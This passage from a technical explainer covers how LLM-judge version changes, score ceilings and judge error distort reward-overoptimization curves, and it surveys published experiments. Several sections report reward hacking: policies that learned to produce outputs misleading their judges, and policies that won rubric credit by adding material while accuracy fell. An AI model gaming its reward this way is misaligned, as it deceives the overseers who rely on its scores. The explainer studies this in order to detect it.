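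Checkpoints could compete in the same way, although Xu and colleagues didn't try this. For a run with twelve checkpoints, a round-robin takes 66 matches, the Swiss-style format takes 30 and a fixed reference takes 12. Most of the extra matches would be between checkpoints of similar quality, where verdicts are informative, and the scores would be in logits, with no ceiling at 100 percent. But all the entrants would come from the same run, so if the policy gradually adopted a style that the judge overrates, later checkpoints would keep beating earlier ones and the tournament would show steady progress.

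## What happens to the curve when the judge changes version?

A new version of a judge can give different scores to the same responses. If one version scores the early checkpoints and another scores the late ones, the switch may create a false peak in the curve or hide a real one. The examples so far assumed the same judge throughout, which is hard to guarantee because most judges run on a provider's servers.

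### How two versions get into one curve

Some model names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer model, so the same evaluation script may call one judge in March and another in June. A name that includes a release date is safer, but the provider can still change how it runs the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which many companies host with their own hardware and software. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so some of these changes were probably too small to affect a judge's scores. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes larger changes in 2025,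 when infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

Researchers also mix judge versions when they score later checkpoints months after the earlier ones, or plot a new curve over a published one. The original judge may no longer be available by then. AlpacaEval 2 uses the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview as its standard judge, and OpenAI shut this model down on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The page also gives a second date, October 23, 2026, apparently by mistake, since a user replying to OpenAI's forum post *Deprecation notice* pointed out that the model was already gone. The reference answers still exist, but researchers can no longer get new verdicts from that judge through the ordinary API.

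OpenAI will shut down other judges, including GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and may give as little as two weeks for previews, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. A project can therefore lose its judge halfway through, as happened in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading in two languages. The provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones.

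### A spliced curve

In this example with invented numbers, two policies improve over the first three checkpoints, then policy A stays level and policy B gets worse. The judge grades from 1 to 10, and its grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across responses, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is 0.45 points.

| Average grade at checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
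| Policy A, same judge throughout | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Policy A, stricter judge from checkpoint 5 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Policy B, same judge throughout | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Policy B, more lenient judge from checkpoint 5 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Changing the judge's version swaps the two policies' curves, because the stricter judge gives policy A a false peak and the more lenient judge hides policy B's real decline.

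Error bars don't help detect the false peak. With 805 prompts per checkpoint, a drop of 0.3 standard deviations is about six standard errors, so a significance test would confirm the peak, and adding prompts would make it look even more certain.

The shape of a drop in win rate can help identify its cause, because a change of judge version produces a sudden step, while overoptimization usually lowers quality gradually. The two are hard to tell apart when a run has only one or two checkpoints after the switch. Near the top of the scale, where win rates bunch together, a switch to a more lenient judge would also raise the curve less.

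### Three ways in which a new version can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how much real updates change a judge's scores. They fixed the exact weights of successive versions of three open-weight judges and had the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. The proposals came from conference submissions whose reviewers had already rated their soundness and identified flaws. Forty-eight of them, including 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, served as *anchors*, a fixed test set. Another 300 formed a pool more typical of what a judge would have to score.

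The paper describes a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z contains the judge's assessments of a proposal on separate criteria such as soundness and novelty, w contains the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a grade. An update can change the scores in three ways:

- **Origin.** If b changes, every proposal moves by the same amount before g converts the total into a grade, and the order stays the same.
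- **Order.** If the weights in w change, some pairs of proposals swap places.
- **Resolution.** If g becomes nearly flat, different proposals get the same grade.

The table gives the main results. Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations, and rank agreement is again Kendall's τ.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
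| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement, old with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Rank agreement, new with itself | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

These results show that newer judges are not always stricter, contrary to the common belief that Zhang and Yang tested. Three updates are too few to show whether judges more often become stricter or more lenient.

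Qwen comes closest to a moved origin, because the shift was almost the same on the anchors and the pool. That shift is slightly larger than the one in the spliced curve. The ranking also changed a little, since the two versions agreed with each other somewhat less than each agreed with itself. Zhang and Yang found that a linear correction removed less than 8 percent of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. This matters less for Qwen because most of that variation was noise, which largely averages out over hundreds of prompts. When they repeated the scoring, the movements of individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 between the two passes.

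Gemma's average shift was small, but it combined large movements in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that the order changed. The reversal isn't conclusive, because a judge that only spread its grades further apart would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, without changing their order. The rank agreement of 0.51 between the versions is better evidence, since it is far below each version's agreement with itself. Either way, subtracting one constant from the new scores would not make them comparable with the old ones. A curve that switched from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would change in slope as well as height.

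The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one. It gave 93 percent of the pool the same score, so a curve based on it would be almost flat whatever the policy did. The judge still seemed to read the proposals, since it wrote a different justification for each one and, when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, while changing the sampling temperature made little difference.

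Zhang and Yang also report that the Mistral update replaced 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent. That figure overstates the effect of the update, because two runs of the old version already disagreed on 38 percent of the top group, and the new scores contain so many ties that the selection depends heavily on how the researcher breaks them.

The newer versions might simply know more about the research topics. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is compatible with no effect. The test was limited because the facts touched on only about 5 percent of the flaws reviewers had found.

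The same update can also have a different effect on other material. On computer code, Qwen showed no detectable shift, while Mistral became 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but still used a range of scores. Zhang and Yang didn't test responses from a policy in training, so their results indicate what size of shift is plausible but can't be used to correct other curves.

### The anchor audit

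Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on the anchors before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls. The researcher asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are the same, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
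| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10 percent of accept-or-reject decisions | Use the anchors to convert old scores to the new scale |

They chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two further pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the average score fell from 5.96 to 5.25. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash. In both cases, the judges could still tell sound proposals from flawed ones, and the audit recommended conversion.

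But these trials applied only the thresholds for resolution and for accept-or-reject decisions. If Zhang and Yang had also applied the test for changed order as the table states it, the GPT pair would have failed, because the two versions' rankings of the anchors agreed with each other at 0.85, while each version agreed with itself at 0.89 and 0.92, respectively. Qwen would have failed too. Almost any real update will reduce agreement a little, so the test needs a margin that separates slight changes in order from serious ones.

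The shift measured on the anchors can also differ in size from the shift on the pool. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter on the pool but only 0.45 stricter on the anchors, while Gemma's shift was larger on the anchors than on the pool. Converting the GPT scores still reduced disagreement on accept-or-reject decisions in the pool from 33 to 19 percent.

For an overoptimization curve, rescoring is usually better than conversion, even if only the origin has moved. The Qwen shift on 48 anchors has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.49 standard deviations, so a correction of 0.31 could be wrong by more than half the height of the false peak in the spliced curve. Every checkpoint on one side of the switch would share that error. If the researcher has saved the responses, rescoring 12 checkpoints on 805 prompts takes 9,660 calls and needs no correction. Conversion is more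 useful for comparing a new curve with a published one whose responses are unavailable. It requires anchor scores from both versions, so someone must collect the old version's scores before the provider retires it.

### Win rates after a change of judge

If a new judge version shifts every score by the same amount, the win rate from pairwise comparisons does not change, because the judge compares w · z_A + b with w · z_B + b and b cancels. The win rate can still change if the new version weighs the criteria differently or makes fewer random errors.

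Suppose the new version is more consistent, so that every latent quality gap implied by its judgments is 1.5 times as large. A policy that won 80 percent of comparisons would now win 89 percent, and one that won 20 percent would now win 11 percent, even though neither policy changed. The switch would look like progress for any policy that was above 50 percent and decline for any that was below it.

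Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how upgrading a judge affects its accuracy on fixed sets of responses that people had already judged. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading comparisons. Further increases in size, up to 32 billion parameters, brought smaller and less regular gains. Successive releases of another judge, MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise benchmarks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

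Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable win rate, because accuracy doesn't show which side the errors favour. As an extreme example, suppose a policy should win half its comparisons and two judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If all of one judge's errors favour the policy and all of the other's favour the reference, the measured win rates are 70 and 30 percent.

Biases differ between judges. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues measured the bias toward answers with meaningless padding at 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. If a policy's answers have been growing longer through padding, switching from a judge with a strong bias toward padding to one with a weak bias would lower the win rate. The lower win rate might correctly reflect poor answers, but the decline would appear at the checkpoint where the judge changed rather than where the padding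 began.

### Does agreement with people reveal the change?

Researchers often validate a judge by how well it agrees with human graders, so a natural safeguard when the version changes is to check whether that agreement has changed. Sunkavalli tested whether this works. Twelve judges, including five pairs of older and newer models, graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Before collecting data, Sunkavalli registered a "silent drift" hypothesis that a new version would become stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human graders stayed the same.

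The measure of agreement was quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The table also gives the ordinary correlation with human scores.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
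| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five shifts in strictness were statistically significant. Kappa also changed detectably in four of the five pairs, and the result for Llama was inconclusive, so the data refuted the hypothesis.

Kappa is nonetheless a poor way to detect a change in the judge. It rose when the judge's average moved toward the human average and fell when the judge's average moved away. Kappa barely changed when Llama's average shifted by 71 points, from 30 points above the human average to 40 below, because the new average was about as far off as the old one. Correlation would have been even worse, because it ignores any constant difference between judge and human. It stayed level or rose in every pair, even when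 Claude Sonnet became 133 points stricter.

That shift equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, more than twice the shift in the spliced curve. Anyone who graded one group of students with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good later group with Sonnet 4.6 would see a large false decline. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this decline on average, though a typical error of about 7 points remained.

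Directly comparing the two versions' scores on the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, between the two versions of Opus, took about 100 essays. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so the shifts may partly reflect changes in how Amazon served the models, but either cause would distort the curve.

### Judge or policy?

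These comparisons assume that the researcher knows when the judge changed. To detect changes, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model shifts how often it picks each token, so repeated short queries can detect the change cheaply. But a detected change may not affect the scores, so the anchors are still needed to measure whether it does.

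*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled responses, to decide whether a falling score comes from the judge or from the system it evaluates. The method was designed for commercial products that a judge monitors continuously, but the same question arises for a policy in training. The current judge regularly rescores the anchors. Since the responses and labels are fixed, any drift between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. When the product's scores fall and the anchor scores shift at around the same time, the method attributes the drop to the judge.

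Li tested a method for detecting judge changes on two real ones. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed the kind of model as well as the version, and raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected this change in all 60 simulated runs on a dataset of assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on a dataset of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

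The stricter scoring prompt was the harder test because it lowers scores, as a real decline in quality would. At the most cautious setting, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant responses and in all 120 on the summaries.

Frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm. Li found that when nothing had changed, a common procedure, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs on the assistant responses. A researcher who tests the anchors at each of 12 checkpoints with a 5 percent threshold has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Li's method avoids this problem by using a test that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results.

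Anchors are informative only if they resemble the responses being scored. A new judge version might score ordinary responses as before but score the style that the policy develops late in training differently, and anchors from the start of the run wouldn't show this. Including some responses from late checkpoints would help detect the change.

Li's rule also fails when two changes happen at once, because it attributes a change in the curve to the judge whenever the anchors shift at the same time, even if quality has fallen too. If a policy began to decline in the same week that the provider updated the judge, the decline would go unnoticed until someone rescored the saved responses with a single version of the judge.

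## Which published peaks and plateaus survive these checks?

Most of the published peaks survive these checks because they lie near the middle of the scale or well below its top, where a ceiling has little effect. Plateaus and late rises need more careful interpretation, and some of the highest scores are wrong because the judge rated poor responses as excellent.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to satisfy checklists of criteria and had three stronger models grade the same responses. The table compares their design with those of four other experiments.

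| Experiment | Gold measure | Judge | Reference | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues (AlpacaFarm) | Win rate | People or prompted models | Davinci003 | 805 |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Win rate | GPT-4 Turbo | Human-written summaries | 256 |
| Liu and colleagues | Grade from 0 to 9 | gpt-oss-120b | None | 1,000 |
| Yang and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*) | Share of criteria met | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 1,000 medical, 368 science |
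| Mahmoud and colleagues | Share of criteria met | Three models, by unanimous vote | None | 300 per subject |

### AlpacaFarm's peaks, and one that was missing

Dubois and colleagues optimized policies with best-of-n, PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses. They plotted win rate against average proxy reward and repeated the experiment with different sources of preference labels.

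| Labels used for training | Judge of the win rate | Did the win rate peak? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels flipped at random | The same 13 annotators, without flips | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | The same GPT-4 prompt | No |

A ceiling can't explain either peak. PPO's win rate against Davinci003 was 55 percent with human labels and judges and 47 percent in the simulation, and best-of-1024 was a few points lower in both. At those win rates, a fall of 0.3 logits would lower the win rate by about 7 points. That would be detectable, because with 805 prompts a 5-point difference between two checkpoints is statistically significant.

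The judges' preference for long answers is also unlikely to have caused the decline. Best-of-16 raised the average response length from 278 to 570 characters, and both people and simulated annotators chose the longer response more than 60 percent of the time. This bias raises the win rate of a heavily optimized policy, so it would tend to hide a decline.

A ceiling did not hide a peak in the GPT-4 experiment either. The win rate kept rising, and best-of-1024 scored well above PPO, which could not have happened if the measure were saturated. Dubois and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels were too consistent for a peak to appear. They estimated that one annotation differs from the majority of three others 10 percent of the time for the GPT-4 prompt, 35 percent for people and 43 percent for the simulated annotators with flips. Inconsistent labels produce a worse proxy reward model, which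 gives the policy more errors to exploit.

The three main curves can't isolate this cause, because the GPT-4 experiment changed the judge as well as the training labels. A follow-up experiment with best-of-n varied the labels more finely. Without random label flips, the win rate kept rising whether the labels came from the GPT-4 prompt or from all 13 annotators, but with flips it peaked for the full pool and seemed to peak for GPT-4 alone, so random error mattered more than variety among the annotators. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of the labels, and 25 percent was the lowest rate that produced a peak.

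If a response should win 90 percent of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels makes it appear to win 70 percent. The better response still wins more often, but each label carries at most a quarter of the information it had before, so the 10,000 noisy comparisons in AlpacaFarm gave no more information than 2,500 clean ones.

This shows that noise can produce a peak, but not that it produced the one in the human data. Human disagreement isn't random. People may want different things from an answer, or share a blind spot that the proxy then learns.

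In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the same amount of noise with a gold measure that has no ceiling, AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model. When they used best-of-n to select responses by the average score of five proxy reward models, overoptimization appeared with 25 percent of the labels flipped but not with clean labels. Noise therefore promotes overoptimization even when the gold measure can't saturate.

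Clean labels don't rule out a peak, though, since Gao and colleagues found peaks without any label noise. The GPT-4 experiment may have stopped too early to show one. Best-of-1024 reaches at most 5.9 nats, and larger proxies delay the decline. AlpacaFarm's proxies started from a 7-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the largest proxy in the 2022 experiments.

Human ratings of two simulated policies complicate the picture further.

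| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 44% |
| PPO trained on GPT-4's labels, step 30 | 50% |
| PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels, step 40 | 43% |

Training PPO on the noisy labels raised its win rate from 37 to 47 percent with the simulated judges, but people saw no gain. Although the simulated curve resembles the one for human-trained policies, its rise didn't mean that people liked the responses better. The GPT-4-trained policy did improve for human readers, but the comparison covered only one of its checkpoints, so people might still have noticed a later decline that GPT-4 missed.

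### Win rates and an unbounded formula

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three related methods with different losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, for a total of 63 runs. A single dated snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset, so a change of judge version can't have affected the shape of the curves.

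For all three losses, win rates rise and then fall as d increases. Much of this pattern comes from comparing separate runs with different penalties, rather than successive checkpoints of one run. But most individual runs with weak penalties also peaked within the first quarter of the training data and then declined.

Saturation can't produce this hump, because it keeps the checkpoints in the same order. Sampling error is a more serious concern. With 256 prompts, two win rates near 50 percent must differ by about 9 points for the difference to be significant, so a small dip in one run is weak evidence of a real decline. The hump's repetition across losses and model sizes is stronger evidence, even though runs scored on the same prompts share some of their error. Rafailov and colleagues also saw the pattern with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of conversations.

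The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO kept the policy closer to its starting point than the other methods did, so the run may have ended before any peak. This seems a likelier explanation than a ceiling on the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues also explain how quality itself could fall. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely, even if the policy puts nearly all of its probability on C, which nobody has rated. Because the set of preferences is finite and the number of possible responses is enormous, the loss leaves many ways for probability to move to unrated responses.

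The hump is therefore credible, but the 2022 formula that Rafailov and colleagues fitted to it, d(α − β log d), is less credible. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n.

The formula suits a win rate poorly at both ends. It has no intercept, so it equals zero at d = 0. That made sense in 2022, when the vertical axis showed the gain over the initial policy. But an initial policy that can already write a decent summary will sometimes beat a human-written one, so its win rate isn't zero. At large d the formula goes below zero, which a win rate can't do.

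In an invented example, fitting the 2022 formula without an intercept locates the peak almost correctly but makes the rest of the curve unreliable. Suppose the win rate starts at 35 percent, peaks at 60 percent at d = 3 and falls to 50 percent at d = 6, with the gain following the formula exactly. A no-intercept fit to readings at d = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives a peak of 64 percent at d = 3.3. The fitted curve is 9 points too low at d = 1 and predicts a negative win rate beyond d = 8.9.

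A version that respects the scale would be

win rate = σ(r₀ + d(α − β log d))

where r₀ is the initial policy's latent quality gap to the reference. The result always stays between 0 and 100 percent.

Between win rates of 25 and 75 percent, the S-curve stays within 2.5 points of a straight line, which is less than one standard error with 256 prompts. An unbounded formula can therefore fit win rates in that range well and still fail badly near the ceiling.

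The two formulas fit the data equally well, although their predictions diverge past the peak. If both peak at 60 percent at d = 3, they give 57 and 53 percent at d = 4, but 49 and 33 percent at d = 5. Data that reached far past the peak with little noise should have favoured one of them. The measurements support a rise and fall, but they don't establish which formula it follows.

### Rubric scores with plenty of room above them

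Training on rubrics (checklists written for each prompt) has produced some of the clearest recent peaks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to separate test prompts every 20 steps.

| Gold score (%) | Medical: peak | Medical: average of steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average of steps 400–600 |
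|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter policy | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4-billion-parameter policy | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter policy | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

All six peaks lie far below 100 percent, so the policies had plenty of room to improve, but the evidence for the later falls is stronger in some cases than in others. Because each prompt's score must lie between 0 and 100 percent, the standard error of the average has an upper limit. Even at that limit, the largest policy's fall on science questions, from 67.5 to about 46 percent at step 600, is six standard errors. Its 3-point fall on medical questions would be only 1.5 standard errors at the same limit.

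The medical result is probably stronger than this worst case suggests, because the prompts never changed and the later figure averages many checkpoints. But the peak is the highest of about 30 noisy readings, so it probably overstates the true maximum. The two smaller policies declined similarly, which makes a real decline more likely than a lucky peak reading.

The gold judge may still have made more mistakes as the responses changed. But on the science questions, the writing plainly deteriorated late in ordinary training. Every response ran until it hit the length limit, which can be measured without a judge, and the responses had turned into templates with repeated headers and placeholder lists.

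The training reward, by contrast, showed no sign of a problem. For the largest policy, it averaged 98 percent on medical prompts and 95 percent on science prompts over steps 400 to 600. Yang and colleagues also trained versions that ignored a random half of the criteria at each step, which stops the policy from relying on any single one. On science prompts, this raised the late gold score by 7 points but the training reward by only 0.9, so the two runs looked almost equally good by training reward alone.

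*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports both win rates and separate benchmark scores. With simple rubrics, policies for health and finance questions peaked early, and then both measures fell quickly. A quirk of the win rate alone would not explain the drop in benchmark scores. Refining the rubrics with better and more varied example responses delayed the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a plateau instead. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the score from the panel of stronger models rose much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 percent on science prompts, so more of the policy's new credit was undeserved.

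On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with a maximum score of 1, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept improving and reached 0.316, so a ceiling on the benchmark cannot explain the first policy's peak. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

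### When a high score hides a failure

Liu and colleagues show why even a rising curve needs checking for ceiling effects, although saturation makes progress look smaller than it is. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate the grades of gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge, and used the fine-tuned models as judges in training. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, trained for up to 1,200 steps.

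With non-reasoning judges, the gold judge's grade showed the familiar peak, rising and then falling, while the training judge's grade climbed to the maximum of 9 for most policies. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented it. The ceiling on the training grade may have hidden differences between late checkpoints, but it can't explain the fall in the gold judge's grade, which is on a separate scale.

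With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold grade rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly to a nearly perfect final score. Liu and colleagues inspected the responses of one such policy and found that its high scores came from outputs that misled the judge. Without that finding, this would be the best curve in the literature, because the grade never peaked and fell despite heavy optimization.

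The gold curve could not have revealed this, because a policy that fools the gold judge counts as a success by definition. Gao and colleagues also defined success by their gold reward model's scores, but they used the model to study errors in the proxy and did not claim that high gold scores meant good writing.

Measuring beforehand how well the training judges matched the gold judge would not have helped either. Liu and colleagues report agreement on ordinary responses as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement.

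| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold grade late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose toward the top |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose toward the top |

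The judge with the highest agreement produced a fall, and the one with the lowest produced a rise. The two groups differed in their access to the gold judge's written reasoning. Imitating this reasoning may also have copied the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy trained to exploit the imitator learned to exploit the original.

The misleading outputs also worked on a judge not used in training. Liu and colleagues tested two of the Llama policies, one trained with a pointwise judge and the other with a pairwise judge, on Arena-Hard v2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard technical prompts. The benchmark also reports scores with style control, which has a similar purpose to length control.

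| Arena-Hard score | Creative writing, adjusted for style | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted for style | Hard prompts, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, pointwise judge | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that ties with o3 should arouse suspicion. Its raw score of 99.2 percent on 250 creative-writing prompts amounts to about two losses, which looks like a clear case of saturation. The usual remedy is to choose a stronger reference, but the reference models were already strong, so that remedy had in effect failed. Style control lowered the score to 90.8 percent, which looks less saturated and more believable, though the responses were just as bad.

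Adding the judge's error in the policy's favour, e, to the earlier formula W = g(Q) separates the two problems:

W = g(Q + e)

Saturation is a property of g, the function that turns quality into a score. Judge error changes e and can grow during training as the policy learns what the judge gets wrong.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality, Q | 1 | 2 | 0 |
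| Judge's error, e | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Quality as the judge sees it, Q + e | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In this invented example, the worst checkpoint gets the best score on any scale with enough grades to tell the checkpoints apart. Replacing a 0–9 scale with a 0–1,000 scale only changes g. If e grows exactly as fast as Q falls, the curve becomes flat, and near the top of the scale this looks just like a ceiling effect. A high plateau can therefore mean that the policy is still improving, has stopped improving, or has collapsed in a way the judge rewards, and a wider scale helps only in the first case.

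A judge can also mark every criterion correctly and still miss a decline, because the rubric omits whatever got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the policy they had trained on medical prompts using gpt-oss-120b as the judge, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the initial policy on 78.4 percent without it.

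Ratings on a 1-to-7 scale suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9 percent covered errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, accurate or not. The comparison doesn't include human ratings of whole responses, and it covers only the start and end of training, so it can't show when the decline began.

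*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split in medical consultations. During rubric training, coverage of the required content rose by 5 points, while appropriateness, which the reward left out, fell by 28 points to less than half its initial level. Two judges from different model families compared the answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two of three pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all.

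That experiment also gives a rough idea of how judge error can grow. A judge from the same model family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half after. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right, but the rubric-free comparisons support DeepSeek's stricter grading. Scores from the training-family judge also fell, but by less, so a curve based on them alone would have understated the decline.

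## How can a curve be measured so that its shape can be trusted?

The most sensitive check for a peak is to compare the suspected best checkpoint directly with a later one. If quality has fallen by 0.3 logits, the later checkpoint should win 42.6 percent of the time, which with 805 prompts is more than four standard errors below 50 percent. But this comparison measures only one drop in quality, as scored by one judge. Measuring the whole curve takes more work, and each of the usual remedies leaves some problem unsolved.

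### Converting win rates to logits

The simplest remedy is to plot the latent quality gap instead of the win rate p:

gap = log(p / (1 − p))

Converting win rates to logits undoes the compression of the S-curve. A rise from 95 to 99 percent becomes 1.65 logits, more than the 1.39 logits between 50 and 80 percent.

Converting win rates to logits stretches the error bars along with the curve. The standard error becomes about 1/√(N × p(1 − p)) for N prompts and a win rate of p. With 805 prompts, it is 0.07 at a win rate of 50 percent, 0.16 at 95 percent and 0.35 at 99 percent. The curve no longer looks flat, but a fall of 0.3 logits from 99 percent is as hard to detect as it was before the conversion.

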